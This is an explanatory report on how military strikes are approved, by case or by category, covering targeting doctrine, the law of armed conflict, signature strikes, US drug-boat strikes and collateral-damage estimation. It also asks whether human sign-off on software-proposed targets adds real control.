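# Approving Military Targets by Category: Does Human Sign-off on Each Strike Still Add Control?

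## How military strikes are approved, one by one or by category

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and match a weapon, or some other response, to it. A planned air or missile strike normally needs the approval of a particular commander, who takes advice from intelligence officers and lawyers. Under case-by-case sign-off, the commander approves one strike at a time. A higher authority can also approve every target that fits a description before any has been found, which is called category approval. The two are often combined. For example, in March a headquarters authorizes attacks on rocket launchers in a certain district, and in April an officer approves a strike on a particular launcher there.

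Once a category of target has been approved, software increasingly picks out the vehicles, buildings and people that fit its description and presents them to the officer who signs off on the strike. How much control that signature adds depends on what the officer can still change, which depends on how the approval process works.

### The targeting cycle

Two public manuals, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describe the targeting process in detail. Both divide it into six phases, though staffs may run several at once or repeat them.

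1. The commander sets the aims of the operation, the kinds of target that matter most, and who may approve what.
2. Analysts nominate possible targets and work out what each one is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. A board then validates each target, which means checking it against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how a force may fight). Validated targets go onto a list. Hospitals, embassies and the like go onto a separate no-strike list.
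3. Weapons specialists work out which weapon would do the job and forecast the harm to civilians. The forecast is the collateral damage estimate.
4. The commander approves a ranked list of targets. Under NATO's doctrine that list is a formal order to attack what is on it.
5. Units plan the mission, look at the target again and strike.
6. Analysts assess what the strike hit, whom it harmed and whether to strike again.

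*Declaration of Jonathan Manes* (Manes, 2010), submitted to a federal court, includes US Joint Staff briefing slides from November 2009 that describe Phase 2 in plainer terms. The slides list a question for each review: whether the target is developed, whether the intelligence supports it, and whether an attack will further the commander's objectives. They also have the intelligence agencies vote on each target, a step known as vetting. An outsider might take vetting for the main safeguard against hitting the wrong thing, but by 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described it as optional. A commander may ask for it when analysts could easily have mistaken what a target is, or when civilians may also be using it, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander. The stated reason for not requiring it is that vetting every target would leave too little capacity for the risky cases.

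The American text may have changed since then. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian news item relaying Bloomberg, the Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine and expects AI to play a larger role.

Both manuals distinguish deliberate from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff already knows about. They go through the whole cycle, and the force attacks them either at a set time or on call, once it has located them. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. These are either known targets that nobody had scheduled or targets that nobody expected to exist. Crews and staffs follow a shorter sequence of find, fix (establish identity and exact position), track, target (validate, choose a weapon and decide), engage and assess. The formal standards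 of diligence are the same, but the staff may know less about the target at the time of the strike. If an aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may do nearly all of this from the cockpit, with much less coordination.

With or without AI, the final check before a planned strike is not meant to be a fresh decision. In their targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the final steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", although they can end in a change of plan or a cancellation. When a target is unexpected, nobody can have approved that particular object beforehand, only a description. In the same manual, the Joint Chiefs urge commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance when targets are fleeting, since a crew that already knows what its commander wants can act much faster. In practice, following that advice means approving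 targets by category.

### Legal duties and engagement authority

The law of armed conflict places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters, military objects, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require them to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose the weapon, time and method that spare civilians, warn civilians if circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. Lawyers disagree about whether someone has to verify each target or whether verifying the category can be enough.

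Proportionality is judged by what the attacker knew or should have known before the strike, regardless of its outcome. Writing in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, authors who have served in military operations call the test highly subjective because it compares two things that are very hard to measure. They regard precautions as the more protective rule on the battlefield. If they are right, that matters a good deal for how strikes are approved, because precautions depend most on what people can see and do shortly before the strike.

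Allies interpret the principle of distinction somewhat differently. Under NATO doctrine, forces presume, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object is not serving the enemy. The United States entered a formal reservation, arguing that such a presumption could require more certainty than combat allows. An army that defines a target category has to choose between these positions, because its definition will determine how doubtful cases are treated.

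The power to order a strike is called engagement authority. A named commander holds it and can often delegate it, within limits that depend on the kind of target, the weapon, the risk and the expected civilian harm. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, authorizes a level of collateral damage. The supreme commander passes that authority to the task force commander, who may delegate authority for lower levels of damage further down. A target that exceeds one commander's limit goes up to the next. In US practice, who may approve a strike has long depended partly on the casualty estimate. Just Security gives the example of a strike expected to kill two civilians, which might need approval from a one-star general when a lower-ranking targeting team could otherwise have approved it. Sensitive targets go to the president or the secretary of defense, according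 to the slides that Manes submitted. The slides also show that in Afghanistan the approvals and the rules of engagement depended on the nationality of the aircraft assigned to the strike.

### One strike, approved twice

A headquarters can settle three things before anyone finds a target. The first is the category of target that may be struck. The North Atlantic Council approves such categories as "target sets", and a typical one would be an enemy's air defences, including radars, missile sites and airfields. The second is the civilian harm allowance, the expected number of civilian deaths up to which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. The third is the engagement envelope, the limits of place, time, target type and number within which a weapon may engage without a new human decision. Ordinary rules of engagement also restrict where and when forces may strike, but those limits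 become an envelope only when a weapon may fire within them without a new human decision.

A force can decide one of these in advance and the others strike by strike. For example, it can approve a category of targets and still have a general weigh the civilian harm from each strike.

In a hypothetical case, a drone crew watches a flatbed truck leave a warehouse at night with something long under a tarpaulin. The truck turns onto a road that runs through a village. The load might be a rocket launcher or drainage pipe.

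Suppose first that nobody has approved any strikes on trucks in advance. A colonel with engagement authority works through five questions, which the 2009 slides give as the core of damage estimation. Any one of the answers could stop the strike. The first question is whether the truck can be positively identified. The colonel wants a second source, and an intercepted phone call supplies one. The second is who is within reach of the weapon, and the answer is the whole village. The third is whether another weapon or method would spare them, so the colonel tells the crew to wait for open road and picks a smaller warhead. The fourth is how many civilians might still die, and the answer is perhaps two, in a farmhouse near the road. The fifth is whether that is excessive for one launcher, and whether a colonel may decide it. In this army, anything above one expected death goes to a general, so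 the colonel telephones the general, who may well say no.

The same strike can also be approved by category. In that case, headquarters approves "vehicles carrying rocket launchers" three weeks in advance, and a technical team turns the phrase into a target profile that specifies length, number of axles, shape of load and departure from a listed site. The same order lets the colonel accept up to three expected civilian deaths, and it permits strikes on up to twelve vehicles along one stretch of road over ten nights. Within those limits the order requires no new human decision, but the unit's own procedure still requires the colonel's signature. The software matches the truck to the profile, estimates two civilian deaths and confirms that the truck is on the right road. The colonel sees a still picture, a label, the estimate of two deaths and a button.

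| Question | Everything open | All three settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| What is this truck? | The colonel weighs the video and the phone call | The software has matched it to the profile |
| May we attack such a thing? | The colonel and a lawyer decide | Headquarters decided three weeks ago |
| Are two civilian deaths acceptable? | The general decides | Two is less than three |
| Is this the place and time? | The colonel waits for open road | The truck is inside the envelope |

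What remains for the colonel to decide is this:

- whether the match is true of this truck, or whether it is a wrong flag (something the software has put in the category that does not belong there);
- whether anything has changed since the software made its estimate;
- whether this launcher, tonight, is worth two lives;
- whether to wait, to use another weapon or to refuse.

That is still a lot. The third item applies even when the casualty estimate is under the limit. NATO doctrine requires the commander to judge, for each target, whether the harm would be excessive, even within approved levels, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise rule out deciding by casualty estimate alone. The second item may matter most to the people on the road. The Joint Staff said in 2009 that the estimate did not cover unknown civilians who happened to be passing, so somebody had to be watching to notice them.

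But the colonel may not have what each item requires. Catching a wrong flag requires evidence from outside the software, noticing a passing family requires a live picture, and all four items require time. Without them, the colonel still has the right to refuse a strike but has no grounds for refusing.

The second run still relies on human judgment, and that judgment may be more careful, because headquarters had three weeks, a legal staff and daylight, while the colonel had a few minutes at night. But headquarters could not consider anything that nobody knew three weeks ago, such as what this particular truck is carrying and who lives in the farmhouse.

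### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The colonel's software was a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets but does not itself apply force. There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The American definition, from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), depends on what the human operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. It covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The wording may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential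 memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

Category approval occurs on both sides of this line. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive let supervised autonomous weapons select and engage targets other than people to defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers. Whoever switches on such a weapon approves, in one act, the engagement of every incoming missile that fits its profile. A decision-support system also needs a description of what to search for. "Semi-autonomous" weapons fall in between. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that these weapons may engage either individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and that it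 is unclear how the Pentagon reads the second phrase. On a broad reading, an operator could select a group by description and leave the weapon to find its members.

The two differ in how easy it is to see what happened. With an autonomous weapon, everybody knows that no person picked the individual target. In the colonel's second run, a person did pick it, at least formally. A system that fires only after the colonel presses the button counts as non-autonomous under the American definition, however little information the colonel had.

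### Hidden delegation

Hidden delegation occurs when a human formally approves each strike but earlier rules and a machine's sorting settle the outcome. Neither category approval nor software produces it by itself. The colonel in the second run might have caught the drainage pipe. Whether officers in that position do catch such mistakes is an empirical question: once the category, the allowance and the envelope are fixed and the software has proposed a target, does the officer's decision change which strikes go ahead, and does it stop the wrong ones more often than the right ones?

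The second half of the question is needed because an officer who refused one strike in twenty at random would change outcomes without controlling anything. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong because they fall outside the category. One officer refuses 60 of the wrong targets and 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 895 strikes, of which 40, or about 4.5 percent, are wrong. Another officer refuses 5 of the wrong targets and 45 of the correct ones, which is 5 percent of each. That leaves 950 strikes, of which 95, or 10 percent, are wrong. The error rate would have been the same with no officer reviewing the targets, so the second officer has still left the sorting to the software despite refusing 50 strikes.

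A low refusal rate does not prove that an officer has delegated the decision to the software, because an officer with very good software would have few targets to refuse. The refusal rate has to be compared with the software's error rate. To measure that, someone must find out which targets the software flagged wrongly, including any that the officer refused and nobody struck.

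## Defining the category of people or objects that may be struck

Whether the software has flagged a target wrongly depends on how headquarters defined the category. Suppose it flags a plumber's truck leaving a warehouse at night with a load of drainage pipe. If headquarters approved strikes on "vehicles carrying rocket launchers", the flag is an error, and a colonel who stops the strike has caught it. But if the approved category is "vehicles that leave the warehouse at night with a long load", the truck fits the definition. The colonel would then find no error, and the strike would kill the plumber while complying with the order.

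### Status, conduct, object type and traits

Commanders can describe targets by status, meaning membership in an enemy force. Observers need to see a uniform or other proof of membership, and then have very little left to infer. They don't need to see a hostile act, because an attacker may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or cooking dinner. Attackers may not target medics, chaplains, or soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds keep them from fighting.

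A category can also consist of an act, such as planting a roadside bomb. Observers have to see the act and infer its purpose, since two men digging beside a road at 2 a.m. may be burying a bomb or mending an irrigation pipe. If the people are civilians, the act must amount to taking a direct part in the fighting. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 sets three conditions for that. The act must be likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction among protected people and objects. It must cause the harm directly, and it must be designed to help one side of the conflict at the other's expense. Under this guidance, a farmer who planted a bomb last week and is back at work today is a civilian again, although the police may arrest him. American military lawyers reject that result for people who fight repeatedly.

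The legal test for an object is whether it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An air-defence radar qualifies by its nature. Observers can recognize it from its shape or signal, and need to infer only that the enemy owns it and still uses it. A house usually qualifies only because of what people are doing inside it, which a photograph of the roof does not show.

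Lastly, commanders can describe people by traits. Observers assemble a "pattern of life" over days or weeks: which houses a man visits, whose phone he calls, which road he takes, where he sleeps. Each observation may be accurate and the behavior innocent. Analysts have to infer nearly everything that matters legally, namely whether he belongs to an armed group or is about to attack somebody.

Traits therefore differ from the other three. No rule of law permits an attack on men because they drive in convoy, which is at best evidence that they are fighters. An order that lists the traits themselves as the category treats that evidence as enough to attack, and the analyst or program applying the list no longer has to determine whether the traits indicate that someone is a fighter.

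### American signature strikes

The United States has used trait categories most openly in signature strikes, attacks on people whose identities are unknown but who are chosen for their behaviour or other observed traits. George W. Bush's administration adopted the practice in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008. Until then, the CIA had to identify a wanted militant before attacking. In February 2008, the New York Times reported that drone operators could now attack convoys resembling those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Barack Obama continued the practice and, according to the blog Geographical Imaginations (2012), let the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command use it in Yemen in April 2012. By then, strikes often followed a long period of surveillance rather than a sudden threat.

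The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, estimated that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks. His abstract, posted earlier in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters report that drones killed some 500 "militants" between 2008 and 2010. Only 8 percent, about 40 people, were leaders or organizers whose identity the attackers could have known beforehand. Heller also cites an American official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as strikes on identified people had. The official's figure is some evidence that the signatures led to real militants, but it cannot be used to determine how many of the other dead were militants.

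The signatures are known only from leaks and briefings. Scott Englund, writing in the journal Global-e, gives two examples: carrying weapons at a place that terrorists are known to frequent, and communicating with known terrorists. In 2012 the New York Times reported that some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too lax. They pointed out that men loading fertilizer onto a truck might be farmers rather than bomb makers.

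On March 17, 2011, a CIA drone attacked a gathering at Datta Khel in North Waziristan and killed 44 people, including a Taliban commander. According to survivors and Pakistani officials, most of the others were elders and traders at a council to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. American officials insisted that the dead were militants. From the air, a council that a commander was attending could look much the same as a meeting with his fighters.

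The way officials reportedly counted the dead made such disputes hard to settle. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes the New York Times on a method that counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. If a missile killed ten men, four of them farmers, and no investigator could reach the village, the official record would show ten combatants and no civilians. An error rate calculated from such records would be close to zero because of the counting method, however poor the signature was. In its 2013 rules for strikes, the White House wrote that military-age men near a target do not automatically count as combatants. It is hard to tell from outside whether that corrected the newspaper's account or the practice itself.

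### Heller's sorting of the signatures

Heller assessed whether each of 14 reported signatures would satisfy the principle of distinction if the observations were accurate. He judged five adequate: planning attacks, transporting weapons, handling explosives, being in an al-Qaeda compound and being in an al-Qaeda training camp. He judged four inadequate: being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, associating with known militants, travelling armed by truck in territory held by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, and being in a "suspicious" camp in al-Qaeda territory. The other five could be adequate or inadequate. They included armed men travelling towards a conflict and "facilitators", a term that might cover a bomb-maker's supplier or a landlord.

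The armed men in the truck are not participating in the fighting, because riding in a truck with a rifle causes no direct harm to anybody. Doing so could still be evidence of membership in al-Qaeda, but only if people outside the group rarely did it. Many tribesmen in rural Yemen carry rifles, so on these facts the attacker has no lawful target.

Suppose the drone crew also knows that the truck is on its way to a battle, where the men will fight on al-Qaeda's side. Under the ICRC's guidance, travelling to carry out an attack is already part of the attack, so the men are now targets. Heller's signature of armed men travelling towards a conflict covers this case, but it is only possibly adequate, because the crew has to know which side the men will join and whether they mean to fight at all, and video of a truck on a road doesn't show either.

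Heller considers some of the reported signatures unlawful in themselves and thinks others require evidence that the United States was unlikely to have before it fired. Even the signatures he accepts as adequate depend on what the observers know. "Handling explosives" is a sound category, but an analyst who mistakes a farmer's fertilizer for a bomb will still kill the farmer.

This sorting also applies only in armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, a state is bound by human rights law, which allows it to kill someone only as a last resort to protect life from an imminent threat. Heller concluded that most signature strikes that comply with the law of war would violate human rights law.

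### Soldiers as a category

Defenders of category approval have a good reply to much of this: armies have always attacked soldiers by category. A gunner who shells an enemy column does not know the name of anyone in it, and hardly any lawyer would object. So not knowing the targets' names cannot be what is wrong with a signature strike.

That seems right, but it leaves open whether the description is a good one. "Men in enemy uniform" is an excellent description because the enemy issues uniforms to its soldiers, and civilians have good reason not to wear them. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 men in a district are fighters. If all the fighters wear uniform and nobody else does, the category contains exactly those 200 men.

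Suppose that nobody wears a uniform and the category is "armed men in trucks". It fits 80 percent of the fighters and, because rifles are common in the district, 10 percent of everyone else. That is 160 fighters and 980 civilians, so about one match in seven is correct. A narrower category, such as men whom a drone crew believes it saw firing a mortar, might fit only 40 percent of the fighters and, because the crew makes mistakes, one in 1,000 of everyone else. That is 80 fighters and about 10 civilians, so nearly nine matches in ten are correct. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the comparison with soldiers applies well to men firing mortars and hardly at all to men of military age in a bad neighbourhood.

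The narrower category also misses 120 enemy fighters instead of 40, which is presumably why commanders are tempted to use the wider one.

Unlike a soldier, who knows that his uniform makes him a target and can surrender, a Yemeni farmer does not know which traits on a classified list would make him one. He may match them by giving a lift to a cousin who is a suspected militant, and he gets no warning to stop.

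Membership is also harder to define when fighters don't wear uniforms. Under the ICRC's test, a state may attack members of an armed group at any time only if they have a continuous combat function, meaning their lasting job is to fight, command or prepare attacks. The test excludes the group's cooks, financiers and recruiters unless they take a direct part in hostilities. The United States has defended a broader definition, under which a person's place in the organization can be enough. An analyst using the same intercepted calls could therefore include a courier in the category under the US definition but not under the ICRC's.

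### American approval rules from 2013 to 2025

In May 2013 Obama signed the Presidential Policy Guidance, a set of rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", so it did not bind forces fighting in Afghanistan. Where it applied, officials could nominate a person for killing only if that person posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and capture was not feasible. They also needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. Lawyers and senior officials from several agencies reviewed each name, and the case went to the president if they disagreed or if the target was American.

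On paper this nearly ended signature strikes. But the guidance also had a procedure for striking targets other than identified leaders, such as explosives stores and vehicles rigged as bombs. In April 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Obama had secretly exempted the CIA in Pakistan from the requirement that targets pose an imminent threat to Americans.

By then, officials had already been wrong in one strike about which they were nearly certain that no civilians were present. In January 2015 a CIA drone destroyed a compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, killing Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker, whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. The White House announced the deaths in April. Its spokesman said that officials had targeted the compound without knowing who was there. Hundreds of hours of surveillance had made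 them nearly certain that al-Qaeda used the compound and that no civilians were in it. The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American member of al-Qaeda. Officials had not known he was there either.

The analysts correctly classified the compound as al-Qaeda's, which is an adequate signature under Heller's classification. But they were wrong about who else was inside, and watching for longer might not have helped if the captors never let the hostages out. More care in deciding whether the target fitted its category would not have saved the two men, because saving them required a source with some view of the inside.

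Donald Trump's administration replaced the guidance in October 2017, dropping the requirement that each target pose an imminent threat and the review of each name in Washington. The president approved a plan for a country, and commanders chose targets within it, a fairly pure form of category approval. The default standard was still near certainty that no civilian would die. But the New York Times reported in 2021 that the plans for some countries kept that standard only for women and children, and accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult men. Under those plans, an analyst could approve a strike despite doubts about a man that would have stopped it if the person had been a woman.

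Joe Biden suspended those rules when he took office in January 2021 and required White House permission for strikes outside war zones. In October 2022 he signed a memorandum requiring the president to approve each person added to the target list. It also restored the requirement of near certainty about the target's identity and that no civilians, male or female, would be harmed. Forces could still strike in self-defense without the president's approval. In February 2025, according to CBS News, Trump's new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted these limits and again gave commanders wide latitude in choosing whom to strike.

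All of these presidents treated approval by name as a policy they could adopt or drop, so it protects people only as long as the president chooses to keep it. None of them accepted that the law of war required it.

### Drug boats and the category of "affiliates"

In September 2025 the United States began to attack boats that it suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The government created the category of targets by designating groups as terrorist organizations. *Killing Spree*, a report by Isacson and Walsh for WOLA, a Washington human rights organization that opposes the strikes, contains much of what is known about the category. On July 25, 2025, Trump signed a classified directive authorizing force against 24 "designated terrorist organizations". The list of names is secret. On August 5 Hegseth, whom The Intercept (2025) describes as the "target engagement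 authority", issued an order on how to choose targets. On September 2 special operations forces struck the first boat. Two of the 11 people aboard survived, and the commander ordered a second strike that killed them as they clung to the wreckage.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel signed a memo justifying the campaign three days later. According to the press accounts that Isacson and Walsh gathered, the department's lawyers reasoned roughly as follows:

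- The cartels sell drugs to pay for violence against the United States and its allies, so the United States is in an armed conflict with them.
- In an armed conflict, a state may kill the enemy without waiting for an attack.
- The target of each strike is the cocaine, and the people who die count as enemy casualties or as collateral damage.
- Congress need not approve, because the campaign does not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which otherwise gives a president 60 days.

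The memo is still secret. In *Opinion & Order*, federal judge Paul Engelmayer (2026) recounts his September 2026 ruling that the government had adopted the memo as "working law", meaning that officials apply it as the law in force. He left open whether presidential privilege still protects it. Kalmbacher (2026) reports in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* that the American Civil Liberties Union was still seeking the memo's release in court in late November.

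Officials have been fairly open with Congress about not knowing whom they kill. After a briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said officials did not think they needed to identify the people aboard. They needed only to show a connection to a listed group, which could be "as much as three hops away", according to her account in The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. If each person knows 20 others, three hops from one member of a group reach up to 8,000 people. In a fishing town, many people would know the same people, so the number would be smaller, but it might well include the whole town.

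An official told Congress that the military had counted one of the 11 people on the first boat as a member of a listed group and the other ten as "affiliates". Hegseth's order reportedly requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members or affiliates. That is the lower of the two standards from the earlier rules, and here it is used to decide whether the men are targets at all. A former official who had read the order told the Washington Post that the definitions were so loose that the guidelines were "basically meaningless".

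The criteria are also hard to reconcile with the legal theory. In June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine disclosed that the military uses three targeting criteria, and that evidence of drugs on the boat is not among them. Senator Rand Paul added that weapons are not either. If the cocaine is the lawful target and the deaths are collateral damage, somebody has to weigh the deaths against the value of destroying the cocaine, which is impossible when the boat may be carrying none. If the people are the target, the legal case depends entirely on the meaning of "affiliate".

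WOLA (2025), which keeps a running tally, had counted 249 deaths in 70 attacks on 74 boats by November 30, 2026. That total includes 23 people who survived the initial strikes but whom nobody recovered. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, also counted at least 249 deaths, but at least 81 vessels. On December 5 another strike killed two people. Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) gives the Associated Press's total as at least 248.

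A named official or command has ordered each of these attacks, so the campaign combines category approval with case-by-case sign-off. WOLA's tally attributes the orders for 19 attacks to Trump, 14 to Hegseth, 32 to General Francis Donovan, the regional commander, and the other five only to his command. The decision seems to have moved down the chain of command as the strikes became routine. Neither Trump nor Hegseth ordered any of the seven attacks between mid-July and the end of November.

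The main legal objection is that there is no armed conflict. The cartels have not fought the United States in any sustained way, and critics such as Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, say that ordinary limits on lethal force therefore apply. In his view, none of the people aboard appeared to pose an imminent threat to anyone's life. On this view the smugglers are criminal suspects, and killing them is murder or extrajudicial execution. The designation does not change that, because a government cannot make people enemy fighters by putting their associates on a list. The administration replies that the older method of stopping boats and arresting crews does not work. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that cartels budget for losing 2 percent of their cargo. That may be true, but how well the older method reduces smuggling has no bearing on whether an armed conflict exists.

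If there were an armed conflict, though, the comparison with soldiers would justify attacking the cartels' fighters without knowing their names, but not a man who drives a boat for $500, unless carrying cocaine counts as fighting. In a published opinion on the January 2026 operation in Venezuela, the Justice Department argued that a state may attack people who assist "war-sustaining activities". Under that theory, almost anybody who earns money for an enemy would be a target, including oil workers and taxpayers in other wars.

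Coast Guard searches give a rough idea of how often the intelligence is wrong. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, about one in five of the boats that the US Coast Guard stopped on suspicion of smuggling carried no contraband. At that rate, about 15 of the 74 boats in WOLA's tally would have been empty. However, crews sometimes throw cargo overboard before a search, and the military may choose its targets more carefully than the Coast Guard chooses boats to stop. The comparison also concerns drugs, while the category consists of people with a connection to a listed group. A boat full of cocaine can have a crew with no such connection. In the Venezuelan state of Sucre, where some of the first boats set out, an organized-crime researcher told the Washington Post that local gangs outside the designated groups run the smuggling.

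Reporters have identified some of the dead. The Associated Press spoke to people who had known nine men from the Sucre peninsula. Most of the men had been on their first or second trip, and they included a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver and a local crime boss. In May 2026 a group of news organizations that included Airwars published the identities of 20 people (*Major investigation names 20 victims of US strikes on alleged drug boats*, 2026). These cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because they cover only a small share of the roughly 250 dead and relatives have reasons to leave out a victim's crimes.

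The military could have learned more from the survivors. It has rescued three, sent all of them to other countries, and charged none. Ecuadorian officials told the Washington Post that the Americans had given them no evidence to justify holding the survivor from their country, and they released him within hours.

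## Setting the number of civilian deaths allowed in advance

Once a headquarters has decided whom its forces may attack, it can also decide how many civilians may die in the attacks. In the truck example, headquarters set an allowance of three civilian deaths, but the software only estimated that two would die, and an allowance is only as reliable as the estimates officers compare with it.

### How analysts estimate collateral damage

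The fullest public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The trade newspaper *Defense Daily* reports that a classified edition has since replaced it, so some details may have changed.

Weapons engineers work out how far away each weapon's explosion can seriously hurt people or damage buildings, and add a margin for a miss. An analyst draws a circle of that radius around the target and looks for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the analyst rates the risk as low and stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next of the method's five levels, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually allow a smaller circle.

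1. The analyst confirms that somebody has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The first circle is wide enough for nearly any conventional weapon in the American arsenal.
2. The analyst assumes a precision-guided weapon.
3. The analyst uses the radius for one particular weapon and fuze.
4. The weapon now has to burst underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. The analyst assumes that civilians are indoors and checks which nearby buildings the blast could damage.
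5. If civilian buildings still lie inside the circle, the analyst estimates how many people will be hurt.

A low rating at an early level can still leave some risk. Up to level 3, the engineers' standard is that a person standing in the open outside the circle has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.

At level 5 the analyst applies this formula to each building and adds up the results:

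expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The analyst takes the number of people from a regional table, which has separate entries for homes, schools, shops and so on, by day, by night and during special events. If there is better intelligence about a building, the analyst uses that instead. The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the circle and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half.

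Suppose the target is a workshop beside a four-storey apartment block that measures 100 feet by 50. The block has 20,000 square feet of floor space. Half of that is inside the circle, and all of that half is in the outer part. If the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the affected half holds 40 people, and multiplying by 0.25 gives 10 expected casualties. If the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is 5. If one corner of the block reached into the inner part of the circle, the factor would be 1 and the estimates would be at least 40 at night and 20 by day. Moving the aim point a few yards can therefore cut the estimate by three-quarters, although the real danger to the residents falls much more gradually.

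The formula predicts casualties, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define to include the injured as well as the dead, but officers and reporters often treat the result as a number of deaths. A limit of ten casualties is stricter than one of ten deaths, so published figures are not always comparable.

When analysts estimate civilian deaths, they do not count unknown passers-by, as the Joint Staff acknowledged in 2009. They assume that the weapon will work properly, and they ignore secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank or an arms cache exploding, because nobody can predict those reliably. Strikes with tank guns and most aircraft cannon need no formal estimate. When time is short, an aircrew or a forward observer can make a rough estimate in the field, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "degraded mode".

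Defense Daily describes a strike in west Mosul on March 17, 2017, in which two of these limits mattered. An American bomb killed two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon, it also set off explosives that the Islamic State group (ISIS) had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A lower allowance for civilian deaths would probably not have saved them, because nobody had counted them.

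The Joint Chiefs of Staff say in a footnote that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. In those cases, an estimate of civilian deaths can be right about the neighbours and still omit the victim, because analysts count only the people around the target. For example, if a truck carrying drainage pipe is mistaken for a military target, the estimate leaves out the plumber driving it.

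The definition of the category also affects the number of civilian deaths expected. Suppose a fighter lives with his wife, three children and two adult brothers, and a bomb would kill them all. An analyst who counts the brothers as civilians expects six civilian deaths, while one who counts them as "affiliates" expects four. An army can therefore bring a strike under its allowance by widening the category, even though the same people would die.

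### How the estimate determines who approves

US forces called their allowance the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, or NCV. The president or the defense secretary normally set it for an operation, and a regional commander could set it if they had not.

Suppose the NCV is 5. The strike on the workshop passes by day, when the estimate is 5, but not at night, when it is 10, so the analyst marks it "day attack only". If the estimate were above 5 at every hour, the strike would need approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power, as they often did.

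### American allowances from 2001 to 2018

The practice grew out of a strike that was called off on October 7, 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. Peter Gersten, who then ran the military's Predator drone cell, told Defense Daily that the crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car. A lawyer at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, stopped the attack because the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree in advance on how many civilian deaths to allow. If the limit was six and four people were in view, a general could go ahead even if the lawyer objected.

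This is one participant's recollection, and Gersten plainly resented the lawyers. If it is accurate, the allowance began partly as a way to end arguments about particular strikes. The lawyer had asked who the four people were, and an allowance of six would have made it unnecessary to find out.

The values were usually classified, and the known ones come mostly from leaks and interviews. The main sources are Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, and Military Times.

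| Campaign | Reported allowance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, troop surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, troop surge of 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Military Times, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
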